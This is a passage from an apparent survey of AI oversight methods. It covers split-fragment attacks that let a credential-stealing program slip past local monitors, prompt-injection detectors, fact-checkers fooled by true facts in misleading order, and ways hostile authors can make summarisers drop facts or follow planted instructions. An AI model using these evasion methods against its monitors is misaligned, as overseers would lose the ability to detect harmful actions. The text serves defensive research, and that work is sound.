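Other datasets resemble R-Judge in this respect. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found that average command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910 on records of agents working in software environments. In another dataset, a table of which tools usually appeared in unsafe steps had an F1 score of 0.901, but this fell to 0.495 on areas of work that the table didn't cover.

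A cue that predicts the labels doesn't necessarily influence a real checker, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger also edited the cues and checked whether the verdicts changed. When they reworded a tag that marks text from outside sources, the share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked fell by 8.33 percentage points, and the whole drop came from steps labelled safe. The same edit had no net effect on how often GPT-5.6 Luna blocked a step. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are broken, since a checker can reasonably take note of a tag that identifies outside text.

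### Removing the local evidence step by step

To avoid such accidents, Hu and Wang built a test in which they controlled how much evidence each chunk contained. Three AI agents each write part of a report, and a final agent combines the parts. In the harmful cases, the parts combine into a program that steals login credentials. The program stays the same, but a single part reveals less of it at each stage of the test.

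Hu and Wang compared three monitors. One follows data along a visible path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. Another judges one part at a time by statistical features such as its length and wording. The third sees the parts together. The table gives their AUROC and groups the stages by what is still visible in a single part.

| What one part still shows | Path-following monitor | One-part statistical monitor | Monitor that sees the parts together |
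|---|---|---|---|
| A visible path to the sensitive action | 1.00 | 0.86–0.87 | 1.00 |
| No path, but odd-looking text | 0.50 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |
| A mixture of odd and ordinary text | 0.50 | 0.63–0.71 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary-looking text only | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

All the harmful cases in the test are split, even those in the top row, where every monitor does well. As on AgentDojo, the local monitors fail because clues are lost.

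The statistical monitor's score stayed slightly above chance, ending at 0.60, which suggests that some difference remained, although the score varied by about 0.07 between repeated runs. The difference was of no practical use, because the monitor caught only 2% to 3% of these attacks even when Hu and Wang allowed it a false-positive rate of 10%.

The perfect scores in the last column need more caution, because Hu and Wang planted a marker in the parts so that this monitor could identify which ones belonged together. They describe it as a control, and a real attacker wouldn't supply a marker. They also ran a version in which the parts could not be combined into anything. The monitor's score should have dropped to chance, but it was still 0.857, possibly because of a leftover difference in length.

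### A detector built by someone else

Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with AgentDojo's detector, in case the monitor they had built themselves was weak. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives AI agents 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email and paying bills, and hides malicious instructions in the data that the agents' tools return. Its detector is a small language model that checks each tool output separately and stops the agent if it flags any of them, which is the alarm-if-any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the detector raised too many false alarms and prevented agents from finishing ordinary tasks.

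The detector's AUROC was at least 0.82 on plainly split attacks. By the formula above, the distance between those fragments and harmless tool outputs was therefore at least 0.4, a large enough difference for a local checker to detect. After Hu and Wang made the fragments locally benign, the detector gave them an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for real harmless outputs.

Joining the locally benign fragments end to end didn't help, and the detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.50. The joined text contained everything needed to notice the attack, but the detector didn't check how the parts were related. A different monitor, which scored whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object, had an AUROC of 1.000. It checked for exactly the relation these fragments had, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would detect a relation its designers hadn't anticipated.

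### A monitor trained only on harmless text

Because defenders rarely have examples of the next attack, Hu and Wang trained a monitor on harmless reports alone, without any planted marker, and had it flag combined reports that looked different. Across four versions of the attack that differed in how the fragments were labelled, its mean AUROC was 0.874. A statistical monitor that saw one fragment at a time stayed at chance, between 0.475 and 0.504.

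Despite an AUROC of 0.874, the monitor caught only 25% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, and only 6% at 1%. It usually ranks a harmful report above a harmless one, but many harmful reports don't score high enough to stand out from the most unusual harmless ones.

The comparison with the one-fragment monitor also doesn't show that a checker had to combine the fragments to find a usable signal. Each fragment in this test contained an unbroken stretch of program code, and a simple check for code in one fragment at a time scored 1.000. The fragments were therefore easy to tell from harmless text, and the statistical monitor failed because it measured the wrong features. Hu and Wang report this and point to AgentDojo for evidence that a strong local detector can fail too. Their 0.874 result does show that the combined text contained a usable signal.

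### Wider views that still miss the attack

Hu and Wang then let the attacks run to see which monitors could stop them. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless runs. With no defence, the locally benign attack succeeded in 58% of runs with Llama-3.1-8B, 78% with Qwen2.5-7B and all runs with two larger Qwen models. More capable models were better at following the attacker's instructions. Monitors that saw one fragment at a time did not change any of these rates.

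They gave other monitors wider views of 50 attacks on one of the larger models, Qwen2.5-14B:

| View | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, as written | 0 |
| All fragments, after trying standard decoding methods | 0 |
| Reconstructions of the hidden content proposed by a language model | 6 |
| All fragments, read by the ready-made neural detector | 10 |
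| All fragments, decoded with the attacker's own method | 50 |

The bound applies only to checkers that see a single fragment, so it doesn't explain the failures in the middle rows, where the monitors had all the pieces but couldn't identify what they formed. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, came closest to solving the problem as a defender would have to. It flagged 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless runs, for an AUROC of 0.521. It proposed code-like reconstructions for both.

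The monitor in the last row had information that no deployed defender has, because Hu and Wang gave it the method used to disguise the fragments. They present its result as a ceiling, which shows that the fragments contained the evidence for a monitor that could decode them. It blocked all 50 attacks, but the true share that gets past it could still be as high as 7% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). On an independently published attack, monitors without the decoding method again blocked none of 50, and the monitor with it blocked all 50.

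### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used three fragments. In a smaller test with two, three or five fragments, a one-fragment monitor had an AUROC of 0.000 and caught no attacks. With ten fragments, it had an AUROC of 0.972 and caught 90% of attacks. An AUROC of 0.000 is far from chance, because it means every harmful case scored lower than every harmless one. Reversing the score would have separated them perfectly, so the fragments can't have been statistically identical to harmless text, even though the monitor missed the attacks.

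The harmless material in the main tests was also easy to tell apart from the attacks, because it consisted of ordinary reports with no program code, so any sign of code was suspicious. When Hu and Wang used realistic harmless code instead, a monitor that looked for code without decoding the fragments had an AUROC of 0.090, meaning it nearly always ranked the harmless code as more dangerous than the attack. The monitor with the decoding method still separated the two perfectly, but it would need a new threshold, because the harmless reports had scored no more than 0.120, while the harmless code averaged 0.897 and the attacks scored 1.240.

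The harm in nearly every test was a program, which has a recognisable structure once assembled. Hu and Wang also tried one harmful instruction in everyday language, and the monitor trained on harmless text had an AUROC of 0.753. After they removed formatting clues, this fell to 0.406, compared with 0.956 for a program. The harm in the hospital report is also in everyday language, since its two clauses are in plain English and need no decoding.

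## Do fact-checkers that verify one claim at a time catch a misleading whole?

Hu and Wang's attacks were mostly computer programs. Automated fact-checkers examine ordinary prose, one claim at a time instead of page by page. They are good at finding false statements, but a text can mislead readers without containing any.

### The standard method

The usual method for long texts comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It has three steps.

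1. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information. "She was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" becomes three facts, about her birthplace, her profession and her prizes.
2. For each fact, software finds relevant passages in a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support the fact.
3. The text's score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts.

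A language model's FActScore is the average score of its answers, leaving out questions it declines to answer. Min and colleagues chose to score individual facts because sentences are often only partly true. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies because they fit the assumptions fairly well.

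### What claim-by-claim checking does well

Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked every fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. If any error had failed a whole biography, one with a single wrong date would have been treated the same as one that was mostly invented.

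Since each statement gets its own verdict, the method also shows where errors occur. They were more common late in a biography and in biographies of obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as its subjects became more obscure. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate, since 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had one.

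The method also scales well. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automated version and ran it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. For each system, the best variant estimated the overall score to within 2 percentage points. Individual verdicts were less reliable. ChatGPT judged single facts more accurately than a smaller model, but most of its mistakes were to accept unsupported facts, so its totals could be too high. The smaller model made more mistakes, but it both accepted unsupported facts and rejected supported ones, so the errors largely cancelled out.

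The main benefit for oversight is that a writer who expects this check can't safely invent facts. But the writer can still mislead with true facts, and Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit human-written text that contains intentional or implicit deception.

### True sentences in a misleading order

Suppose a local newspaper prints this account of a bakery's bad week:

> The oven broke. The shop sold no bread for a week. Customers complained. The head baker resigned.

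Readers will gather that the broken oven caused the shortage, and that the baker left because of the trouble that followed. Now swap the first and last sentences:

> The head baker resigned. The shop sold no bread for a week. Customers complained. The oven broke.

The baker now seems to have caused the shortage by leaving. Every sentence is still true, so a claim-by-claim checker gives both versions four out of four. A more accurate checker would do the same, because reordering the facts doesn't change how many are true. Order is one of the five kinds of dependence between chunks described earlier.

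*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. It contains 1,303 television transcripts and book passages, averaging about 4,200 words. Each comes with a correct summary, averaging 259 words. The language model GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, and software shuffled them. The model then wrote a new summary in which the same events happen in the shuffled order.

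Each source has four such false summaries, whose difficulty depends on the number of inversions, or pairs of events in the wrong order. The shuffle degree is the number of inversions divided by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n events. The four events in the bakery story form six pairs. The second version gets five of them wrong, since only the shortage and the complaints are in the right order, so its shuffle degree is 5/6, or 0.83. If the only change were moving the resignation up to second place, two pairs would be wrong and the shuffle degree would be 0.33. A lower degree makes the lie harder to detect, because more of the story is in the right order.

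A truthful summary can also tell events out of order, for instance in a flashback. The benchmark therefore includes a rephrased version of every summary, true or false, that tells the story differently but still claims that the same events happened in the same order. A good checker has to work out that claimed order, which may differ from the order of the sentences.

Two people checked a sample of 200 false summaries and 200 rephrasings. At every level, at least 96% of the false summaries had a different meaning from the correct one, at least 98% kept the individual events intact and at least 94% read smoothly. The check was modest, since only one person judged most of the items and one of the two was an author of the paper. On five sources that both judged, they agreed in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the question.

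The table gives the AUROC of three checkers. FActScore and the whole-text checker both used GPT-4o mini. AlignScore uses a different model and checks one sentence at a time.

| Level | Shuffle degree | FActScore | AlignScore | GPT-4o mini reading the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 0.5085 | 0.5651 | 0.6877 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 0.5106 | 0.5689 | 0.6639 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 0.5024 | 0.5682 | 0.6317 |
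| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 0.4965 | 0.5630 | 0.5857 |
| Average | | 0.5045 | 0.5663 | 0.6423 |

FActScore performs at chance, as expected of a method that ignores order. AlignScore does slightly better, and Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because its pieces are larger. The whole-text result shows that the same model can detect some of these lies when it can use the connections between facts. But its score of 0.6423 is still poor, and it was the best of any existing checker Zheng and colleagues tried. The next best, Qwen3-32B, averaged 0.6349, and models with fewer than 4 billion parameters were close to chance.

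Checkers gave similar scores to the original and rephrased summaries. Zheng and colleagues welcome this as a sign that storytelling devices such as flashbacks don't mislead the checkers. This is weak evidence about FActScore, though, because a checker that ignores order would also pass.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and there appear to be no published MontageLie results for stronger 2026 models. A current model reading the whole text might score much higher than 0.6423. A stronger model would help FActScore little, because it would only judge the individual facts more accurately, and those facts are true.

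### Adding a check on the order

Zheng and colleagues also designed a checker, DoveScore, that still splits the text but keeps track of time. It separates event facts ("the oven broke") from descriptive facts, which have no place in a sequence ("the shop is on Mill Street"), and checks each against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, in the order the source gives and in the order the text claims, and calculates the shuffle degree between the two lists. The order score is 1 minus that degree. The final formula is

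DoveScore = α × (share of events correct) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions correct),

where α is the proportion of facts that are events.

If the second bakery story also mentions Mill Street, it has four events and one description, so α is 0.8. Every fact is correct and the order score is 1/6, so the result is 0.8 × 1 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.33. The truthful version scores 1, but FActScore gives both versions 1.

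On MontageLie, DoveScore with GPT-4o mini averaged an AUROC of 0.6525, which is 14.8 percentage points above FActScore but only about one point above the same model reading the whole text. DoveScore did better than whole-text reading at the three easier levels and slightly worse at the hardest (0.5787 against 0.5857). The low scores come from the model's errors in extracting, checking and sorting facts. If it did all three perfectly, every correct summary would score 1 and every false one less, for an AUROC of 1. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further research.

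Even with better sorting, DoveScore would miss other ways of misleading with true facts. Suppose the baker resigned a day before the oven broke, because of a family illness. A report that puts the two events side by side may suggest that he sabotaged the oven, but DoveScore would give it a full score because the order is right. This kind of inference misleads models as well as people. In tests reported in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 14 models accepted over 65% of rumours that no single true post established. A monitor that looked for direct support improved accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

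DoveScore also needs a source that gives the true sequence of events. A reviewer of the hospital report has no correct version to compare it with, and the danger in that report comes from a definition, which isn't an event in a sequence.

### When the prominent part of a claim is true

A single claim can also mislead if its most noticeable part is true and another part is false. Suppose a table from a medical trial shows average pain falling from 8 to 5 among older patients and from 7 to 3 among younger ones. A paper claims that the treatment reduced pain in both groups, most of all in older patients. A checker can easily confirm that pain fell in both groups, but has to use all four numbers to see that it fell by 3 in older patients and by 4 in younger ones, which makes the last part of the claim false.

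Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, call such claims compositionally infeasible. They suspected that models often check only the most prominent part of a claim and accept the whole claim if that part holds. Ordinary benchmarks can't reveal this shortcut because their false claims usually come from changing something prominent, such as a number or the direction of a trend. A model that checks only the prominent part rejects these claims, just as a model that checks every part does.

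Liu and colleagues therefore made about 200 compositionally infeasible claims for each of three existing benchmarks, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. People removed the ambiguous claims and any that were true by accident. On all three benchmarks, all eight commercial models rejected fewer of the new false claims than of the ordinary ones. This table shows the share of false claims that three of the models rejected.

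| Model | Trial reports: ordinary → new | Tables: ordinary → new | Charts: ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |

GPT-5.4, a frontier model of early 2026, lost only 2.0 to 5.4 points, and the smallest of those drops is within the paper's sampling error of about 3 points. The weakness is much smaller in the best model tested, at least on short claims with the evidence at hand. However, some of the caution shown in the table extends to true claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 52.6% of the true claims about charts, and GPT-5.4 accepted 55.9%.

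To test whether the models failed because they overlooked relevant facts, Liu and colleagues gave them a list of isolated facts from the evidence, which would be the four pain scores in the example above. This did not consistently improve accuracy. Accuracy rose when the researchers added statements about how the facts combine, such as the size of each fall in pain, and came close to the maximum on trial reports and tables when they supplied the full conclusions. The models often failed to combine the facts even when they had them.

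Splitting claims into subclaims made Gemini 3.0 Flash stricter, but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Liu and colleagues told the model to list all the subclaims and accept a claim only if the evidence supported every one. "Most of all in older patients" would then be a separate item that the checker can't skip. The model rejected more of the new false claims, but also more true ones. Its results under different instructions fell on a single curve, on which accepting more true claims meant accepting more false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results without special instructions fell on the same curve.

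### What the text leaves out

FActScore checks only the statements in a text, so it can't penalise an omission. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that scores high for accuracy. It describes her exclusion from the line of succession but omits how she returned to it and became queen.

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure by splitting up the information that an AI system received, then checking whether and how each piece appears in its reply. Because the checker has a list of these pieces, it can detect when the reply omits one.

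One model breaks the background information into facts and gives each a weight of 1, 2 or 3, according to how much the reply's conclusions depend on it. Another model compares each fact with the reply and gives the fact four scores between 0 and 1. These scores, which come from a theory of human deception, measure whether the reply omits or buries the fact, distorts it, changes the subject to avoid it, or obscures it with vague language. The fact's manipulation score is the average of the four, and the reply's deception index is the weighted average of the manipulation scores for all the facts.

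In the desert guide example from an earlier section, suppose the author knew that the route has no water (weight 3), takes nine hours (weight 2) and starts at a car park (weight 1), but the guide mentions only the last two. If the missing fact gets 1 for omission and 0 for everything else, its manipulation score is 0.25. The deception index is then 3 × 0.25 / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.125. FActScore would give the guide a perfect score because both facts it mentions are true.

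An index of 0.125 is low for a guide that could kill someone, because averaging the four scores dilutes the score of a reply that omits one vital fact and reports everything else honestly. Cai and colleagues also tried using the highest of the four scores, but the average worked better with all 15 models they tested. They say this is because deceptive replies tend to spread the manipulation over several of the four categories.

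They tested DECOR on 600 replies from a model under pressure to deceive, such as a financial adviser with a reason to misrepresent risk. Two experts labelled each reply. With GPT-4o as the checker, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DECOR | 0.935 |
| DECOR without weights | 0.910 |
| DECOR without weights or splitting | 0.891 |
| GPT-4o asked directly whether the whole reply is deceptive | 0.899 |

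Splitting helped here, unlike in MontageLie. The checker had to account for each fact, so a fluent reply was less likely to distract it from a missing fact. The best alternative, which scores the system's reasoning and its final action separately, reached 0.931, so the advantage was tiny. DECOR scored higher with newer models, up to 0.974 with Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison with whole-reply judges used only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether splitting still helps a stronger checker.

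Conversations were much harder. On 47 dialogues of up to ten rounds, DECOR's AUROC was 0.654, and the best alternative reached 0.597. Both figures had a standard deviation of 0.064, so DECOR's lead is uncertain.

DECOR also requires knowing what the writer knew. An overseer knows this if the AI system worked from a supplied file, but may not if the system did its own research. The method could still help with the hospital report, since the reviewer knows the rule that an inspector must test every lift before it carries people. A checker could take that rule as one of its facts and check how it is presented across the whole report. That would give it a reason to look for both clauses, although it would have to read all 100 pages and notice the connection.

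### Does splitting a claim preserve its truth?

All these methods assume that the pieces of a text faithfully represent it. For a single claim, this means the claim is true exactly when all its pieces are true. A model might split "The shop sold no bread because the head baker resigned" into "the shop sold no bread" and "the head baker resigned". If the shop sold no bread for some other reason, both pieces can be true while the claim is false. A careful splitter would add a third piece stating that the resignation was the cause.

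There seems to be no accepted standard for how carefully a claim must be split. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 works relevant to the use of formal methods in fact-checking, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim into atomic claims preserves its truth, though they caution that their search wasn't exhaustive and one may exist elsewhere. As a first step, they propose stating the requirement in natural logic, which reasons about ordinary sentences without translating them into formulas, and then testing whether existing splitters meet it.

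The practical evidence is also mixed. Kekatos and colleagues cite research in which splitting improved accuracy but also introduced noise and sometimes made later checks harder.

Even a split that preserves truth might lose what the text implies. The misleading bakery story never uses the word "because", so no piece of it states the false cause. Kekatos and colleagues discuss an argument by Chan and colleagues that logically sound claims can still mislead, because readers infer more than the words support. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a real limit on formal methods, but think it matters less for arithmetic. In one study they cite, a system that used a logic solver to check financial claims against filed data accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92.

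## What is lost when an overseer reads summaries of summaries?

The fact-checkers in the previous section compare a text with a reference, such as a source or a list of facts. In recursive summarisation, models summarise each chunk and then summarise the summaries, and the overseer reads only the final summary.

Reading summaries of summaries can catch things that alarm-if-any can't, because it brings distant passages together. If both clauses of the hospital report reach the final page, the overseer sees them side by side and can object. But a model that summarises chunk 12 on its own has only the text a local checker would have, and nothing in that text shows that the exemption for trial lifts is the most important thing on the page.

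### Summarising novels in stages

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built a system at OpenAI that summarises books in stages. They wanted to train a model on a task that takes people a long time to judge, and judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Their software cut each book into about 200 chunks of roughly 600 tokens. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each chunk in at most 128 tokens, then summarised these summaries in groups of 10 to 13. After about three rounds of merging, a book of 120,000 tokens became a summary of at most 384 tokens, roughly 1/300 of its length.

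The model learned from people's preferences between pairs of summaries. People judged each summary only against its direct input, which at the upper levels was other summaries. They could therefore approve a summary that was faithful to its input even if that input had already lost the main point. Wu and colleagues say that letting people consult the book might have reduced the build-up of errors, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once.

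They tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020, each of which two people had read. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but on average the model did much worse than people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them. When another model answered questions about a story, it did better with the summaries one level below the top than with the final one (21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers), because the last merge had lost useful details.

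Some of the errors came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. He wants a dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small hints of love or resentment run through a whole book. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme can disappear at the first level of summaries. This is the same accumulation problem as in the earlier suitcase example.

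### How much a short summary can hold

Better training can fix some of these errors, but a short summary can't answer every question about a long text. Index, a problem in communication complexity (the study of how much information people must exchange to solve a problem), shows why.

Suppose a document contains n independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. One person reads it and writes a summary, without knowing which fact will be asked about. Another person sees only the summary and must answer a yes-or-no question about one of the facts.

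*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof that the summary must be long, taken from David Woodruff's lecture notes. It measures uncertainty in bits. Before reading the summary, the reader has one bit of uncertainty about each fact, the same as for a fair coin flip. If the reader's answers are wrong with probability e, the uncertainty left about each fact is at most the binary entropy,

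H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The summary must therefore provide at least 1 − H₂(e) bits about each fact. Since the facts are independent, information about one doesn't help with the others, and the requirements add up to n(1 − H₂(e)) bits. A summary that is m bits long can't provide more than m bits of information, so

m ≥ n(1 − H₂(e)).

For 90% accuracy, e is 0.1 and H₂(e) is about 0.47, so the summary needs at least 0.53n bits. For a document with 1,000 such facts, that is at least 531 bits, so allowing one wrong answer in ten shortens the summary by less than half.

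The limit matters when the compression is extreme. Imagine a 300-token summary of a 300,000-token transcript that contains one independent fact in every ten tokens, or 30,000 facts. A token chosen from about 65,000 possibilities can carry at most 16 bits, so the summary can carry at most 4,800. By the formula, the reader can answer at most about 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Ordinary prose carries much less than 16 bits per token, so a readable summary would do worse.

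Real documents are easier in one respect, because their facts are related. Someone who learns that a hospital has no lifts can answer every question about lift brakes. Most of the facts are also unimportant, and a good summary leaves them out. But whoever writes the summary has to decide what is important before knowing the question. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) lists details that later questions often depend on but summaries tend to lose, including exact values, negations and rejected options.

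The limit also disappears if the reader can ask first. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the reader can then name the fact in about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for 1,000 facts, and the writer replies with one more bit. An overseer who knows what to ask, or can go back to the original, avoids most of the problem.

### Loss over several levels

A fact reaches the overseer only if it is kept at every level of the summary tree. If each of three levels keeps it with probability 0.9, it reaches the overseer with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If each level keeps it with probability 0.5, that chance falls to 12.5%. Once a summary drops a fact, later summaries can't restore it unless the model can look at the original again.

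Summaries are more likely to lose harm that depends on two facts. If each clause of the hospital report has a 0.9 chance of surviving each level, independently of the other, both survive all three levels with probability 0.73², or about 53%. At 0.5 per level, the probability is 1.6%.

These calculations assume that each level keeps a fact with the same probability regardless of what happened at earlier levels, which can easily be wrong. If every summariser keeps the same 90% of facts, three levels lose no more than one does. Losses can also be larger than calculated, because upper levels have to fit material from more pages into a similar space and may drop facts that the lower levels kept.

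A study of coding agents allows a rough check. When an agent's context window fills up, its software often asks the model to summarise the work so far, then continues with only the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, only 1.7% would have survived ten rounds, but about a third did. Rules that survived the first summary were much more likely to survive later ones, perhaps because the model had already stated them clearly. Each agent updated its own summary in a chain, rather than merging summaries in a tree, and the runs that reached ten summaries may have differed from the shorter ones. Still, the result suggests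 that much of the risk of losing a rule comes from the first summary.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a theoretical paper, is more pessimistic. It predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. It also predicts that a system that keeps the originals and can return to them will avoid this growth.

### What summaries leave out in practice

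Omissions seem more common than inventions in at least some settings. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 invented statements. It also cites an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, in which 47% left out something important and 42% contained an invention.

Merging adds errors of its own. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, summarised legal records and novels of over 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 models. For one novel, they checked each claim in the final summary against the book:

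| How the system produced the summary | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging summaries only | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging summaries that cite passages | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Merging summaries alongside key sentences from the book | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging the key sentences without summaries | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

Giving the model key sentences from the book helped, but only when it also had the summaries. Without the summaries, it tended to focus on minor events. These results come from a single book. The percentages in the first and third rows would fit summaries with only 22 claims each, so the improvement might amount to three claims. Newer models may also make fewer errors.

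Vague wording can lose information without making a summary false. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) tested a system that answered 1,540 questions about long conversations using only summaries. The system got 24.5% wrong. In 41.3% of these errors, the answer was missing from the retrieved summaries. In another 28.8%, a vague phrase had replaced the detail, as when "Sweden" became "her home country". In the hospital report, a summary might say that the lifts must pass "appropriate safety inspections" before use. That would be true, but it would give the overseer no reason to ask about trial operation.

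The losses also follow patterns. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 150 novels by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with summaries written by people. The models' summaries focused more on the ends of the books than the human ones did. In real sessions between users and coding agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to touch, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A safety overseer would often care most about those instructions.

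### Anthropic's monitoring summaries

In February 2025, Sumers and colleagues described hierarchical summarisation, Anthropic's two-level tree for monitoring Claude's use of computers. Its first level reduces an interaction of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. That can be a thousandfold reduction in one step, more than the novel summariser achieved in its whole tree.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-level summaries with the original interactions, which came from real use and from internal attempts to misuse the system. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. The accuracy figure includes summaries rated "Mostly", which may have minor faults.

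These are good results, especially since the summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a kind of harm its instructions hadn't specified. A summariser that can report anything suspicious is more flexible than a classifier trained on a fixed list of harms.

But these averages come mainly from ordinary text, and such tests give little evidence about authors who want something omitted. The sample did include deliberate misuse, but the published figures combine it with ordinary use, and trying to misuse Claude isn't the same as trying to mislead the model that summarises the session. If 2% of ordinary summaries miss something critical, a determined author will try to write text that causes such a miss every time.

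The second level is even harder to judge. Reviewers started with the report on a user. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Anthropic then compared the system's classifications of users with the reviewers' conclusions. This procedure can reveal false alarms, but if a report leaves out the harm, the reviewer has no reason to open the originals. The user would then count as harmless, so the measured recall could be too high.

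### A test on harmful computer tasks

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same two-stage method outside Anthropic. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, includes 52 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, such as disabling a firewall. They first tested monitors that judged an agent's actions step by step under the alarm-if-any rule. These monitors usually caught 65% to 85% of the harmful tasks, averaging 77%. Summarising the individual interactions and then judging a combined report improved this by up to 13%, with a larger gain for the stronger of two Claude monitors.

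Tian and colleagues suggest that the summaries help a monitor see how actions fit together. Copying a folder of pictures may be part of a backup or the first stage of a theft, and a single command doesn't show which. Their explanation is plausible, but they scored the monitors only on harmful tasks, so the results include no false-positive rate. A monitor that called every task malicious would have scored 100%. The improvement could mean that summaries help monitors recognize harmful tasks, or just that summaries make monitors more likely to call any task malicious.

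The test is also easier than the problem this section describes. Most runs finished within 8 to 10 steps, so the summaries had little to leave out. The agents followed harmful instructions openly and were not asked to mislead a summariser.

### Authors who want something left out

Someone who wants to hide something can choose facts that a summariser is likely to drop, and this is easier because summaries drop facts in regular patterns. An ordinary author doesn't choose facts this way.

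Suppose a summariser keeps all important facts except those of one kind, which make up 4% of the total, and keeps half of those. It keeps 98% of important facts overall. But if a hostile author knows the pattern and can put the crucial fact in that form, there is a 50% chance that one level of summary will omit it. If three levels share the weakness and act independently, the chance that the fact never reaches the overseer is 87.5%. The risk from a hostile author therefore depends on the summariser's worst rate for any kind of fact the author can use, which an average doesn't reveal.

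The author can also address the summariser directly, because it reads everything the author writes. Language models don't reliably separate text they should describe from instructions they should follow, so a passage in the document may influence the summary without the overseer ever seeing that passage. A human assistant who found a note in a report asking them to skip page 12 would mention the note, but a model might simply comply. Chen (2026) found in *Governance Decay* that an author could bias summaries towards dropping a rule, and that keeping a copy of the rules outside the summary largely prevented the resulting violations.

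Anthropic keeps its exact summarisation prompt secret to reduce the risk of such attacks. This makes the summariser harder to predict, but an author may still learn how it tends to behave by experimenting with similar models.

### Citations and random reading

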